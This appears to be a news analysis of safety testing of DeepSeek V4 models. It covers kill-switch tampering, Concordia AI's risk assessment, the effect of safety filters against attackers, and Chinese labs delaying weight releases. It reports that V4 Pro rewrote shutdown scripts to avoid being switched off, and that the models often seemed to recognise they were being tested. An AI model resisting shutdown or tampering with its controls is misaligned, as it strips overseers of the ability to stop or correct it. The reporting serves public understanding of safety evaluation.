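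A trading program usually can't tamper with its own kill switch, because it only generates orders. An AI agent that can edit files may be able to reach the switch, so its developer has to make sure that the switch works and that the model doesn't tamper with it. The sharp drop to 2% suggests that V4.1 Flash was mostly trying to finish its task and would follow a clear instruction. This is reassuring only if everyone who deploys the model gives that instruction.

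DeepSeek initiated the other evaluation itself. It paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to test the August version of V4 Pro for dangerous abilities in five areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of human control. The consultancy compared it with Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and the April version of V4 Pro.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the August version less dangerous in all five areas than the most capable models, and much safer than its predecessor. The model could help people find and exploit security flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It did better than human experts or other human baselines on some biology tests. To avoid being switched off, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without extra filters and in 12%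 with them.

Filters also helped against determined attackers, who cut the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Filters restored between 18 and 47 points. With filters on, Concordia AI judged the model at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models. That comparison unfairly favors DeepSeek if the other models ran without filters. Anyone who runs V4 Pro without filters depends on its built-in safeguards. Stan (2026) noted in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the American research group FAR.AI had already called those safeguards brittle.

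The consultancy had an incentive to be lenient, since it advises AI companies and would presumably like more such work. It says that it fixed its fee in advance, and that DeepSeek did not help design the tests and could not change or block the findings. These are better terms than many outside testers get. The consultancy also published several results unfavorable to DeepSeek. The July index covered evidence only up to early June, so DeepSeek got no credit there for this assessment.

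Both groups warn that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Concordia AI saw this frequently in the shutdown tests, so the true rate of resistance could be higher than 40%, or lower if the model treated the shutdown script as a puzzle to solve.

DeepSeek's safety improved considerably between April and August under the same founder. The company took its first outside investment in June, but those investors got no say over releases, and nothing on record connects them with the improvement. Regulators' worries about losing control of AI, pressure from business customers or a decision by Liang could each explain it equally well. Whatever the cause, a developer's origin in trading evidently does not fix its level of safety.

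### When the testing happens

Concordia AI published its assessment in late November, more than three months after the date on the version it had tested. That was too late to inform the decision about whether to release the weights, though the report can still help users decide how to deploy the model and help DeepSeek improve the next one.

Other Chinese developers have done some of this work earlier. Stan reported that Tencent brought in two safety firms, including Fangcun, to test its Hy4 model before release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying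 a model's weights for safety reasons (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

Two weeks is a short delay, and saying publicly that a model is almost too dangerous to release is also a good way to advertise it. But the delay gives the developer time to change its mind, much as a trading firm can when it runs a new strategy with a little money before committing more. A company founded by academics was the first Chinese developer of open-weight models to adopt this practice publicly, though DeepSeek may have quietly delayed a model without giving a reason.
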